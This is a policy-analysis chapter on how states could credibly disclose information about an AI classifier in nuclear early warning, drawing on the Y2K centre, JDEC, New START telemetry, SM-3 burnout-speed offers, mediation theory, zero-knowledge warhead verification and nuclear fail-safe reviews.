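A government can keep a pledge to have humans in the loop and still run a dangerous system. Saltini and Pan argue that such pledges provide "little more than an illusion of safety" unless the state can also show that an accidental launch is very unlikely. They propose that states agree on a numerical limit for this risk, for example less than one chance in 10 million per year. States would estimate the risk with an event tree, a method that nuclear power regulators use to work out how a single failure could lead to an accident.

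Suppose that once a year the invented country's classifier gives high scores to a group of false tracks. The radars fail to expose the error one time in 100, the officer then fails to reject it one time in 100, and the commander and leader act on it one time in 1,000. Together these give one accidental launch in 10 million years, which is the proposed limit. Now suppose the classifier has been right so often that officers approve half of the errors that reach them. The risk rises fiftyfold, to one launch in 200,000 years, but the second draft sentence is still true because the officer still endorses every warning.

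The example shows why a rival, or a legislature at home, should keep asking questions after receiving a pledge of human control. But compliance with a numerical limit would also be hard to prove. A country would need about 30 million years without an accidental launch to demonstrate such a low rate from experience alone, so the estimate depends on the probabilities analysts put into the tree. The figures for human behaviour are the hardest to justify, and Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method is weak on human and organisational factors. They think the attempt would be worthwhile even if it failed, since governments would learn how little their promises guarantee.

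A rival would also find a declared limit as hard to check as a pledge of human control. It would want to see the numbers the limit is based on, including how often the radars fail to expose an error. A state could safely publish the limit but would have good reason to keep some of those numbers secret.

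## Limited disclosure between governments

Limited disclosure means giving selected or filtered information to chosen governments under agreed restrictions. For example, a government might privately tell a rival how often its radars miss an error, even if it won't publish that rate. The disclosing government controls who receives the information, how it is filtered before release, and what the recipient may do with it.

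These controls are not equally strong. The owner applies the filter before sharing anything, so the filter does not depend on anyone else's good faith. The owner also chooses the recipients but cannot stop them from passing the information on. A limit on use is only a promise, and an agreement cannot make officers forget a rival's weakness once they have learned of it.

The United States and Russia have tried limited disclosure of warning data, recordings of missile tests and the speed of missile-defence interceptors. None of these cases involved AI, but in each one, one side wanted evidence and the other wanted to protect a sensor or a weapon.

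### The Y2K centre

By the late 1990s Russia's warning system had serious gaps. Steinbruner's *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* describes a network that could not continuously watch every attack route with even one kind of sensor. The United States had its own reason to worry, since a Russian officer with poor data is more likely to mistake something else for an American attack. In January 1995 a Norwegian research rocket looked to Russian radar crews like a Trident submarine missile. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the crews.

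Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to share information on missile launches. Russia broke off the talks the following spring to protest NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, but they resumed because of the Y2K bug. Older computers stored years as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900. Officials did not expect this to launch a missile, but it might cause a satellite or radar to falsely report an attack.

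American officials wanted a joint centre that used data from both countries. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*, the Russians balked at revealing the strengths and weaknesses of their system. Washington settled for supplying all the electronic data, and Russia could add reports by telephone. The exchange was very unequal, but the Americans could benefit from it without Russian data because they wanted Russian officers to be better informed.

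The Center for Y2K Strategic Stability opened in an office building at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado, near NORAD's underground command post but outside it. Eighteen Russian officers worked there between 21 December 1999 and 16 January 2000. Each crew had three Americans, three Russians and two translators, with a secure telephone line to Moscow. NORAD sent them processed reports, not raw sensor readings. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000) lists the seven facts the crews would share about a launch: its time, starting point and direction, the time and place of impact, the booster type, and whether there was one missile or several.

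The new year brought no false alarm, so the crews never had to persuade anyone that a warning was mistaken. Before midnight, they did, awkwardly, detect three Scud missiles that Russia was firing at Chechnya, although the centre was supposed to monitor only launches of 500 kilometres or more. Moscow probably already knew that American satellites could detect a Scud, but even a heavily processed report reveals that a sensor detected the event.

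### The Joint Data Exchange Center

Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement for a permanent centre in Moscow, the Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC), on 4 June 2000. The text, in the White House's *The President's Trip to Europe* (2000), uses all three controls. Only the two governments would receive the information. They could not pass it to anyone else without the owner's written consent, and they could use it only for the purposes of the agreement. The filter was more elaborate:

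| What each side would report | How precisely | What this would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Launch time | To the minute | How exactly the sensors time a launch |
| Launch point | To one minute of latitude and longitude (up to about 1.9 km) | How exactly they locate it |
| Direction | To one degree | The likely target |
| Number of missiles | "Single" or "multiple" | How well the system can count |
| Source of the data | Not given | Which satellite or radar detected the launch |

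The rounding matters most over long distances. If the reported direction is off by half a degree, the estimated impact point of a missile flying 10,000 kilometres moves by about 55 kilometres. The agreement left the format for reporting impact areas to be settled later. Steinbruner considered the other figures too crude for a useful estimate and pointed out that the reports would include no margins of error, making them hard to compare with Russia's own data.

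The JDEC format was even less precise about the number of missiles. An American report would have used the same word for five missiles as for five hundred, though the number can matter in judging an alarm. Stanislav Petrov doubted the Soviet alarm of 1983 partly because it showed only five missiles.

The filter nevertheless seems to have satisfied both governments. Steinbruner writes that Russia would have received essentially what the United States had long sent to its allies and many of its own regional commands. This limited the American risk, because Washington had already accepted that the information would circulate widely.

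Steinbruner worried mainly about how the exchange would work in a crisis. On an ordinary day, the centre could easily explain a strange launch. But if American aircraft were operating near Russia and Moscow feared a surprise attack, Russian officers would have to ask whether the Americans had delayed or altered the data. A report of no launches could not settle that question, because an attacking country would report the same thing. Steinbruner therefore thought a limited exchange might increase suspicion when it was most dangerous. Podvig worries instead that better warning could make Russian leaders more willing to launch on warning.

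The centre never opened. The agreement postponed the question of taxes and barred construction until the two sides had settled who would be liable for damage. In about 2001, a Pentagon official told a seminar covered by Fox News that Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the building work. The official thought testing could start at the end of 2002 if the two sides resolved these issues within two months. By then, George W. Bush's administration was reviewing the whole project, and in June 2001 the building chosen for the centre stood abandoned on an overgrown lot.

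Collina (2010), in *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification*, blames the delay first on taxes and liability, then on Russian objections to Bush's plans for missile defence. The tax dispute was real, but governments that badly wanted a centre could have solved it, and the Y2K centre had avoided it by being in Colorado. Neither explanation concerns the filter, so the two countries had found an acceptable level of disclosure and still did not put it into practice.

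Later attempts were no more successful. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev revived the idea in 2009 and 2010, and NATO proposed a joint data centre in 2012. The National Academy of Sciences' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021) records that Putin dissolved his government's working group on missile-defence cooperation with NATO in October 2013. The Pentagon suspended military contacts with Russia in March 2014, after the annexation of Crimea.

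### Missile-test telemetry

A missile on a test flight radios measurements such as acceleration and fuel use to its engineers. A rival's ships and listening posts can intercept this telemetry and read it unless the engineers encrypt it. During the Cold War, each superpower wanted to read the other's telemetry and hide its own, and Soviet encryption caused a serious dispute in the arms talks of the late 1970s.

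The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 settled the dispute almost entirely in favour of openness. With narrow exceptions, the two sides had to broadcast unencrypted telemetry from every test of a long-range ballistic missile. They also exchanged recordings and the information needed to interpret them. Both needed the data to check the treaty's limits on the weight a missile could carry and the number of warheads on it, since a missile's acceleration helps to reveal its load. The Jamestown Foundation's *START Treaty Not Ready, While Afghan Cooperation is Stalled* calls the exchange a key part of verification and confidence-building under the treaty, which expired on 5 December 2009.

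The talks on a replacement, New START, were harder because Russia was developing new missiles and the United States was not. A rule that applied equally to both countries would therefore have revealed more about Russia. Putin said that month that if the Americans wanted information on Russian offensive weapons, they should supply information on their missile defences.

The two countries compromised on a much smaller exchange. Each year they would share telemetry from an equal number of launches, up to five each. The country that conducted the launches would choose which ones to share and could encrypt the rest. The exchange left out interceptors, which the treaty did not cover. New START no longer limited the weight a missile could carry, so the telemetry mainly served to build confidence.

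Exchanging data on equal numbers of flights made the arrangement acceptable to Russia, but letting each government choose its own flights weakened the data as evidence, because a government could leave out an embarrassing test. The data it did hand over was credible because the recipient could compare it with its own recordings of the same flight.

The exchange ended for reasons unrelated to the data. Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine. In March, the two countries stopped their twice-yearly exchange of figures on nuclear forces (Fortune, 2023). Washington stopped providing telemetry that June, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Treaties had required the two countries to share telemetry for about 27 years in total, far longer than they ever shared warning data, but neither side continued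 the exchange voluntarily once the treaty broke down.

### Speed at burnout

The third case concerns a single number, the top speed of a US missile interceptor. The United States has placed Standard Missile-3 (SM-3) interceptors in Romania and Poland to defend Europe against Iranian missiles. Russia fears that they could also shoot down its intercontinental missiles. Whether they could depends largely on their speed at burnout, the maximum they reach just after their engines stop. A Russian intercontinental missile reaches about 7 kilometres a second, and an interceptor that is much slower cannot catch it from behind.

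In 2011 the Obama administration invited Russia to use its own equipment to measure the burnout speed of an SM-3 interceptor during a test flight. Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi explain in *Revamping Nuclear Arms Control* (2020) that the Russians could have used a ship in international waters off the American test range in Hawaii. The Americans could have kept encrypting the interceptor's telemetry, so Russia would have learned how fast it flew but not how well its sensors found a target.

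This was a better filter than anything in the JDEC agreement. Measuring the speed addressed Russia's fear directly, Russia could do it without trusting the Americans, and the more sensitive information was physically separate. Russia could even have tried to measure the speed without permission, but with an invitation, it would have known when to arrive and the Americans would have committed not to interfere.

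Moscow rejected the offer as "propagandistic". It wanted a legally binding guarantee that the interceptors would never threaten its missiles, and measuring one test flight would not stop the United States from deploying a faster model later. Acton and colleagues have since proposed a broader version in which Russia would observe a test of each SM-3 type meant for Europe, and of any later interceptor faster than 3 kilometres a second before its first deployment there. The two countries had previously agreed that slower interceptors could not contribute meaningfully to defence against strategic missiles.

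Congress limited the sharing of classified missile-defence information with Russia in the defence act for 2012, according to a letter to Obama published by the office of Congressman Turner, a Republican critic of the policy. The letter said Congress acted because testimony and press comments suggested that burnout speed and technology for hitting missiles in flight might become bargaining chips. Turner also complained that after signing the act, Obama issued a statement suggesting he might not feel bound by the limit.

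The law is now stricter. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Pentagon may not spend money to give Russia any classified missile-defence information, telemetry from American interceptors or targets, or information on their burnout speed. Congress extended the ban to China in December 2024.

Acton and colleagues reply that knowing the interceptors' speed would not help anyone defeat the defences. This seems right, since an attacker needs to know how to confuse an interceptor more than how fast it is. Some members of Congress may also have feared that disclosing the speed would lead to negotiated limits on the interceptors, and filtering the data better would not have addressed that fear.

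The same law makes an exception for "information regarding ballistic missile early warning", so the Pentagon may discuss warning software with Russia or China, subject to the ordinary secrecy rules. The exception covers a classifier that only scores tracks for an officer, but less clearly covers a system that also guides interceptors.

### What made the filters work

| Information | Could the recipient check it? | What happened |
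|---|---|---|
| Launch reports at the Y2K centre | Only against Russia's own incomplete sensors | A few weeks of use, with no false alarm to resolve |
| Launch reports at JDEC | Poorly, because of rounding and missing error margins | The centre never opened |
| Telemetry under New START | Yes, against its own recordings | Ended in 2023 with the breakdown of the treaty |
| Burnout speed | Yes, with its own radar | Russia refused and Congress restricted it |

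The two governments exchanged telemetry for years because both wanted the wider treaty and each received something similar to what it gave. The exchange separated reassuring facts from dangerous ones less precisely than the best filter, which was never used, so the quality of the filter did not decide the outcome.

If governments do exchange information, its value still depends on how they filter it, and information about warning software is harder to filter than information about an interceptor. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has nothing comparable yet. A rival would therefore have to rely on what the software's owner shows it.

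### A closed briefing on the invented classifier

Suppose the invented country invites six officers from a rival's warning command to a private briefing. Warning officers are the right recipients because they know how false alarms happen and because their superiors will ask them about the next one. The briefers could cover these points:

| What worries the rival | What to tell its officers | What to leave out |
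|---|---|---|
| A high score might put nuclear forces on alert by itself | Every step between a score and an alert, and who must approve it | Which communication links have no backup |
| The classifier might raise false alarms | It scored about 40 false tracks above 90 last year, and officers rejected them all | The weather, viewing angle or object behind each error |
| Officers might approve whatever it suggests | How many false tracks they rejected when trainers planted them in exercises | How they handled real missiles with low scores |
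| The rules might change in a crisis | Whether an officer must still endorse every warning at the highest alert | How long each step takes |
| An update might remove the human check | A promise to inform the rival if the officer's role changes | The code and the exact score that moves a track to the second list |

The figure on planted tracks would be the most informative. If the officers had rejected 198 of 200 without knowing which tracks were false, the rival could rule out an error approval rate close to the one in the earlier example, where officers approved half of the errors that reached them. The figure would be of little use to a missile designer.

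A country could make the briefing more convincing by borrowing an idea from the telemetry exchange. If it chooses which false alarms to describe, it will choose the ones its officers handled well. It could instead number all of the past year's high-scoring false tracks, let the visitors pick five, and show what the officers did in each case without explaining what caused the classifier's errors. If there were 40 tracks and the officers had mishandled four, the visitors would have a 43 per cent chance of picking at least one of those four, which would make it riskier to falsely claim a perfect record.

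Repeating the briefing every year would create a new danger. A rival could launch a research rocket designed to resemble a missile and see whether the next count of false tracks rose, say, from 40 to 41. Rounding the count to the nearest ten would usually hide one such experiment.

A joint data centre could also reveal which launches a country's warning system misses. Under the JDEC agreement, each side would have reported the long-range missile launches it detected, including the other side's. Russia knows when it launches a missile, so a launch missing from the American reports might have pointed to a blind spot. Suppose the invented country sends reports straight from its classifier's main list, and a rival tests ten missiles with short-burning engines. If the classifier has a 10 per cent chance of missing each launch, the rival has a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one missing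 from the reports (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The country should therefore report a launch only after officers have checked both lists and the radar data.

Steinbruner wanted governments to share both the output of their sensors and the algorithms that interpret it. Both sides would then see every launch at the same time and with the same precision. He thought revealing the algorithms was more likely to improve them than to cause meaningful risk. That view was reasonable around 2001, but it is harder to defend for a learned classifier, because a rival could use it to rehearse an attack.

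When choosing what to disclose, the country should also assume that the visitors will repeat everything to their missile designers. The JDEC agreement let each government decide how to protect the information it received, and the government that supplied it would have had little means of checking. Restrictions on use are still useful because they discourage leaks to other countries and give the supplier a reason to stop the exchange if the recipient breaks them.

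It is unclear where such a briefing would take place. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the Biden administration opened a dialogue on strategic stability with Russia in 2021, which ended after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. China had earlier declined an American invitation to join arms talks with Russia. A briefing needs much less agreement than a treaty, but another government still has to be willing to attend.

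### Standards and response teams

Wehsener and colleagues, of the Institute for Security and Technology, propose confidence-building measures, which stop short of arms limits but make a state's conduct easier to predict. The measures fall into four categories: limits on military uses of AI, shared safety standards, better crisis communication, and education and knowledge exchange. Each measure has versions that require different levels of effort; the easiest is often a remark by an official and the hardest a multilateral agreement. The ideas came from workshops and a tabletop exercise with specialists, so they are better evidence of what experts find plausible than of what would reassure Russia or China.

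Shared testing standards would be among the easiest measures to adopt, because technical participants thought governments could agree on them without revealing sensitive methods. Perry World House, which started a project in 2026 to find measures that Washington and Beijing might both accept, adds that military AI has commercial origins, so some of its testing practices are already public and an agreement could refer to them without involving classified programmes. The invented country could tell a rival which published tests its classifier had passed. However, general reliability tests provide little evidence of how a system handles an event as rare as a missile attack. The main benefit would be a common vocabulary, which American and Chinese officials currently lack even for "NC3".

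A promise not to poison each other's data would be more useful. If the rival kept it, sharing information about the classifier's training would be less dangerous. But poisoned data may go unnoticed for years, and the victim may not be able to prove who was responsible.

Wehsener and colleagues also suggest that national computer emergency teams start handling AI incidents and talk to their foreign counterparts during a crisis. This could work well for civilian systems. But to diagnose a fault in a warning classifier, a foreign team would need its logs and probably the model, and no nuclear-armed state is likely to hand these over. The teams could still exchange conclusions, such as "the fault was ours, and we have switched the software off".

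### Incident notices

That sentence is close to an incident notice, a short message telling a rival that something has gone wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a version of this in 1971. Each promised to notify the other immediately if its warning system detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, when either could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement has no expiry date, and the JDEC text refers to it.

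The 1971 agreement does not clearly cover software that makes a mistake by itself. The test data that appeared on NORAD's screens in November 1979 was neither an unidentified object nor outside interference, and Leonid Brezhnev had to write and ask about it. The agreement might also not cover a classifier that mistook sunlight for a missile launch with a score of 99. Washington and Moscow could add false warnings from a state's own equipment to the agreement, and Washington could offer Beijing the same terms.

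The invented country might send this notice: "At 14:10 our warning system reported a launch that had not happened. Our officers rejected the report by 14:14. No nuclear forces changed their alert status. We have found the fault." A rival that had seen aircraft taking off or unusual radio traffic would then have an explanation. The notice omits which sensor or software failed and under what conditions.

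Governments would also have to decide how serious an incident must be to require notice. The Senate reported that officers met 147 times over 18 months in 1979 and early 1980 to discuss a possible threat to North America. If Washington had notified Moscow each time, the few notices that mattered might have been overlooked. A rule that covered only the next stage, the threat assessment conference, would have produced four notices.

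A rival that had tried to fool the classifier would learn from a notice that it had succeeded. The sender could reduce this risk by waiting a few days before reporting minor incidents, but if an alarm had moved forces, the rival would need to know immediately. A government planning an attack could also send a false notice to explain away its preparations. A notice should therefore report only a mistake by the sender's own warning system and never ask the recipient to ignore its own warnings.

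Messages also have to reach the right people. In 1995, Norway did everything such a rule would have required, but the Russian radar crews still didn't know about its rocket.

### Hotlines for AI incidents

One of the more ambitious measures in the report by Wehsener and colleagues is a multilateral hotline on which an American president could discuss an incident involving an AI weapons system with the Russian and Chinese leaders. The report also lists lines between military commanders at the regional or operational level. These look more useful for early warning, because warning crews have about three minutes for a first assessment, and two presidents could easily take longer than that to get to the phone and wait for translators.

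Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963, and the American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008. A separate line for AI would not solve the most obvious problem with these links, that the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

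Preparing the existing lines for AI incidents would probably be better. Each side could name an officer who understands its warning software and agree on a few standard questions, such as whether people have confirmed a warning, whether a second kind of sensor supports it, and whether the classifier is still running. Operators could practise with invented incidents several times a year. If one government stopped answering during these exercises, the other would at least learn of the problem before a crisis.

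Even a well-rehearsed call would be unlikely to correct a false alarm before the crews had to report it. It could help more in the next half-hour, when leaders are on conference calls and aircraft may already be taking off. The Y2K centre dealt with the delay by seating officers and translators in the same room, in front of the same screen, with the line to Moscow already open.

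## Disclosure through a third party

A government that will not brief a rival directly can still use mediated disclosure, in which a third party or a technical device receives the information and passes on only a conclusion. A simple case is the inspector in the earlier example, who would report only that an officer could reject a score. Such an inspector can look much more closely than the country would let the rival look, so an agreement that would fail under direct inspection may become possible. But both governments have to trust whoever carries out the inspection.

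### Why a mediator should hold something back

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) find in *Mediation and Peace* that mediators can prevent more wars by passing on less than they learn. In their model, two states dispute a prize. Each is either strong or weak and knows only its own strength. A weak state wants to pose as strong to get a better settlement, and a strong state that knew its opponent was weak would rather fight than accept an equal split.

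Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a war would destroy 20 of it. Two equally matched states would get 40 each from a war. If a strong state fought a weak one, the strong state would get 60 and the weak one 20. Each state has a 40 per cent chance of being strong. A strong state therefore expects 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40, or 52, from fighting, and would refuse a simple offer of 50.

The mediator meets each state privately, asks how strong it is and follows a rule that both know in advance. For these numbers, the best rule is:

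| What the states say | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both are weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One is strong, one weak | Proposes 60–40 three times in four, otherwise 50–50 |
| Both are strong | Proposes 50–50 in 37.5 per cent of cases, otherwise quits, and war follows |

A strong state that receives an offer of 50 cannot tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. Under this rule both are equally likely, so it expects 50 from fighting and has no reason to refuse. It would have held out for 60 if the mediator had revealed a weak opponent. Quitting also discourages weak states from claiming to be strong, because they would then risk a war they would probably lose.

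When the states talk through a mediator who cannot impose a settlement, the chance of war is 10 per cent. If they instead talk directly and tell the truth, a strong state always learns when its opponent is weak and then always gets 60. This makes bluffing more tempting for a weak state, so talks between two states that both claim to be strong have to collapse more often to deter bluffing, and the chance of war rises to about 13 per cent. Even a mediator with the power to impose a settlement could not get the chance of war below 10 per cent.

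The result requires a mediator who keeps the private meetings confidential, has no stake in the outcome and can commit to walking away. Hörner and colleagues accept that without that commitment, mediation may be no better than direct talks. The states' secrets also have to be about their strength, since other researchers found that mediation had no advantage when each state's secret was how much a war would cost it. In the example, mediation helps only if the chance that a state is strong is between a third and a half. In laboratory tests, people were more honest with a mediator than with each other, but they did not settle peacefully more often, because even a little dishonesty undid the benefit.

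The logic is still a useful warning to anyone who certifies missile-warning software. If an inspector endorses only sound systems, the rival can infer from a refusal that a system is weak. The inspector could avoid this by sometimes recommending the same precaution whatever the inspection found. For example, the inspector could recommend that both countries wait for radar confirmation before they raise their alert level. A country with a blind spot would then have less reason to keep the inspector out.

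### How an international body keeps secrets

International organisations already handle related kinds of secrets. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) studies governments that have intelligence about another state's violations but hesitate to reveal it, because doing so could expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. These governments can instead share the intelligence with an organisation that is able to protect it. The organisation can then check the claim and act on it without revealing the source.

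Their main case is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material is not used in weapons. In 1992 North Korea told the agency it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The agency's samples suggested it had done so several times, and American satellite photographs showed what looked like hidden waste sites. In February 1993 the agency showed the photographs to its governing board in a closed session, and the board backed a demand to inspect the sites. North Korea refused, complained that the agency was using a hostile country's intelligence, and announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Confidentiality had helped the agency build its case but did not get inspectors into the sites.

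Carnegie and Carson find that as the agency became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more with it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing is the more convincing result, since it follows directly from the reform. The number of suspected facilities could have fallen for other reasons, including the wider inspection rights the agency gained in the 1990s. Carnegie and Carson also note a drawback of the reform, that governments with good intelligence gain quiet influence over what the agency investigates.

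Missile warning differs because the most sensitive information belongs to the state under inspection, but a confidential body could still help that state's rival. Suppose the rival's spies report that a cable in the invented country's warning centre runs directly to a missile base. The rival cannot raise this openly without putting its source at risk. It could tell the inspectors, who could visit the room with the reported cable along with a dozen others. The rival would learn whether the cable existed, and the country would not learn which room the inspectors wanted to check.

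Such a body can also become a channel for espionage, as the inspections in Iraq did. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) accepts that sharing intelligence creates risks for the agencies that provide it and the inspectors who receive it, but considers sharing critical to verification. Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* extends the argument to commercial secrets, which would matter here because private companies write much of the software.

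### Inspecting a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear weapons laboratories have spent decades trying to replace the human intermediary with a machine. Past treaties counted missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large. A treaty covering stored warheads would require inspectors to confirm that an object in a container is a real warhead without learning how to build or defeat one.

The traditional solution is an information barrier. A detector measures the radiation from the container, a computer inside a sealed box analyses the data, and the box shows a green light for a pass or a red one for a failure. Because the box contains secret data, the owner needs to know that it does not leak (certification). The inspector also needs to know that its measurement is genuine (authentication). The owner usually keeps the box between visits and so has time to tamper with it.

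*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes authentication as still an open problem. Under New START, inspectors could use only simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear.

The box can check whether an object has agreed attributes. A project that Russia, the United States and the IAEA ran from 1996 to 2002 tested for plutonium, a minimum mass and a suitable mix of isotopes. An owner who knows the thresholds also knows which fakes will pass. Alternatively, the box can compare the object with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as real. Template comparison is harder to fool but requires a much more revealing measurement.

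*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) proposes a way to compare objects without ever recording the secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In the paper's example, Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob opens nine pairs to check that they match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in each bucket. If he finds 7,352 in both, the bags are equal, but he cannot tell how many marbles came from a bag because he never saw the starting number. If Alice had prepared one dishonest pair, Bob would have had a nine in ten chance of opening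 it.

Inspecting a warhead this way uses neutrons instead of marbles. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested a version of the idea with tubes of droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The tubes contain no electronics to hack. Before the inspection, the owner secretly exposes each tube to as many neutrons as the warhead will block. If the warhead would let through enough neutrons to make 500 bubbles at some position, the owner preloads that tube with 700. After the inspection, every tube shows about 1,200, as if nothing had stood in the beam. The inspector decides at random which set of tubes goes with which object, so an owner who prepares a false set cannot be sure of matching it to the fake.

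The researchers used a pattern of aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead, with seven tubes behind it. They tested a matching pattern and four fakes:

| Object | How often chance alone would produce a deviation this large |
|---|---|
| Matching pattern | About half the time |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | Less than once in a quadrillion tries |
| One steel cube added | Less than once in a quadrillion tries |
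| One steel cube removed | Less than once in a quadrillion tries |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | About once in 77 tries |

The method passed the matching object and clearly exposed three of the fakes. The result for the last fake was less clear, and the researchers suggest a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences that small. They tried only one viewing angle and one neutron energy, and tested no nuclear material. They calculate that with ten objects and a test that misses a mismatch 10 per cent of the time, the best cheating strategy would succeed 19 per cent of the time in a single round, and less often if the round were repeated. Cheating would also risk exposing secrets, because a mismatch leaves part of the object's pattern in the tubes.

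Researchers continue to work on other methods. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof-of-concept device built from separate analogue components. The device counts neutrons only in chosen energy ranges, because recording a full spectrum could reveal the warhead's design.

All template methods depend on the template being genuine, as *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes. If the owner supplies a fake template and matching fake warheads, the fakes will all pass. One remedy, in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), is to pick the template at random from weapons in a setting where they are very likely to be real. A country would be foolish to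 put a dummy on a missile it relies on for deterrence.

### National reviewers

A state can also use its own citizens as intermediaries. In a nuclear fail-safe review, people outside the nuclear command who have access to secret information examine the safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Foreign governments learn that the review took place and perhaps some of its results.

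The United States held the first such review from 1990 to 1992, under the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick. According to Andreasen's *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (2024), Kirkpatrick's commission authorised more than 50 steps. The Pentagon has released the final report only with large parts removed, including everything on reducing risks with China. In its *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, finds good evidence for one result of the review. By 1996 or 1997 the Navy had put coded locks on its submarine missiles, so crews could no longer launch them without a code from outside. The public record contains little about what became of the recommendations on command and warning. The commission also suggested that Washington and Moscow explain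 their command structures to each other and write a shared dictionary of command terms, which would still be useful with China.

Congress ordered a second review in the defence act for 2022, which became law in December 2021. The Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 put missile warning within the second review's scope by including "integrated tactical warning/attack assessment systems". The second review ended in 2024, but none of its findings seem to be public. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, assumed that Congress had not yet been briefed on them, whereas NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that it had. NTI's account is probably more reliable, because NTI helped Congress write the mandate and updated its page later.

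It is unclear how closely the reviewers looked at AI. The part of the act that Berghofer quotes justifies a review by citing new threats in cyber, space and information warfare. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams of NTI calls for a new generation of reviews that cover AI. She argues that earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, people make the important judgements and engineers can test a technology adequately, but that all three assumptions may fail for AI. She adds that suitable reviewers are scarce because the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand AI.

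The idea has some support outside the United States. The European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026) identifies AI in attack warning as a danger and stresses that reviews need no negotiation, treaty or verification. It is a joint statement with NTI, a Chinese institute and two other groups, and its signatories include a former commander of India's nuclear forces and a retired Pakistani army chief. NTI has held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. Russia is not on that list.

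These reviews are good at finding mistakes. For example, reviewers could plant false tracks without warning the crew and discover that officers had come to approve many of the classifier's errors. If the government then retrained its officers, the rival would be safer even if it never heard about the problem.

Such reviews are much weaker evidence against deception. Reviewers who found a secret automatic launch system would report it to the government that built it, which would classify the report. An announcement of a clean review should therefore barely change a rival's mind, much like an ordinary statement of human control.

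A government can still make the announcement more informative. Berghofer cites France as a model because its published defence code describes who oversees nuclear safeguards and separates the people responsible for security from those who would carry out an order. The invented country could say who reviewed its classifier, whether they tested it during live operations, and how many of their recommendations it has implemented. It should not describe the remaining recommendations, because each would reveal a known weakness.

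### What an inspector could certify

An outside inspector, a sealed device and a national panel could all examine the invented classifier, but some claims about it are much easier to check than others:

| Claim | How to check it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| An officer must endorse each warning | Present test tracks and trace the connection to the commander | Whether the officer exercises judgement |
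| The classifier passed an agreed test | Run the test in a closed room and announce only the result | How it handles events outside the test |
| The software is unchanged since inspection | Compare digital fingerprints | Whether the inspected computer is the one in use |
| No other system can alert the forces | Search for other connections | Almost everything outside the search |

Human approval is the easiest part to certify, especially if the country builds it into hardware. Every warning could pass through a single switch that an officer has to close by hand. Without access to the model, an inspector could trace the wiring, feed in a high-scoring test track and confirm that no warning leaves the room until someone closes the switch. The switch would not stop an officer from approving everything, so the inspector would still need to see how officers respond to planted false tracks.

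Disclosing a test result takes more care. The country could begin by giving the inspector a digital fingerprint of the classifier, a short number calculated from the software. Any change to the software would almost certainly change the fingerprint, but nobody could reconstruct the software from it. Cryptographers have built zero-knowledge proofs for neural networks, which can show that a model with a given fingerprint produced certain results without revealing the model. These proofs need a lot of computing power for large models, but a classifier that works on a few dozen features of each track should be small enough for them to be practical.

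A conclusion can be dangerous to reveal even if the proof is perfect. If the inspector declines to certify that the classifier detects missiles with short-burning engines, the rival has found a blind spot. Repeated questions are also dangerous, because a rival that could ask whether the classifier would move a track with a particular score to the second list would need only about seven questions to find the cut-off on a scale of 0 to 100. Both sides should therefore fix the test in advance, limit it to false alarms and release a single result.

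The country might also want to keep any failures private and try again after repairs. That would protect it from embarrassment and encourage it to take part, but it would make a pass weaker evidence. A bad classifier with a 30 per cent chance of passing each attempt by luck would pass at least one of three independent attempts 66 per cent of the time. The inspector could reduce this problem by limiting the number of attempts and telling the rival the limit.

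### Hidden systems and later updates

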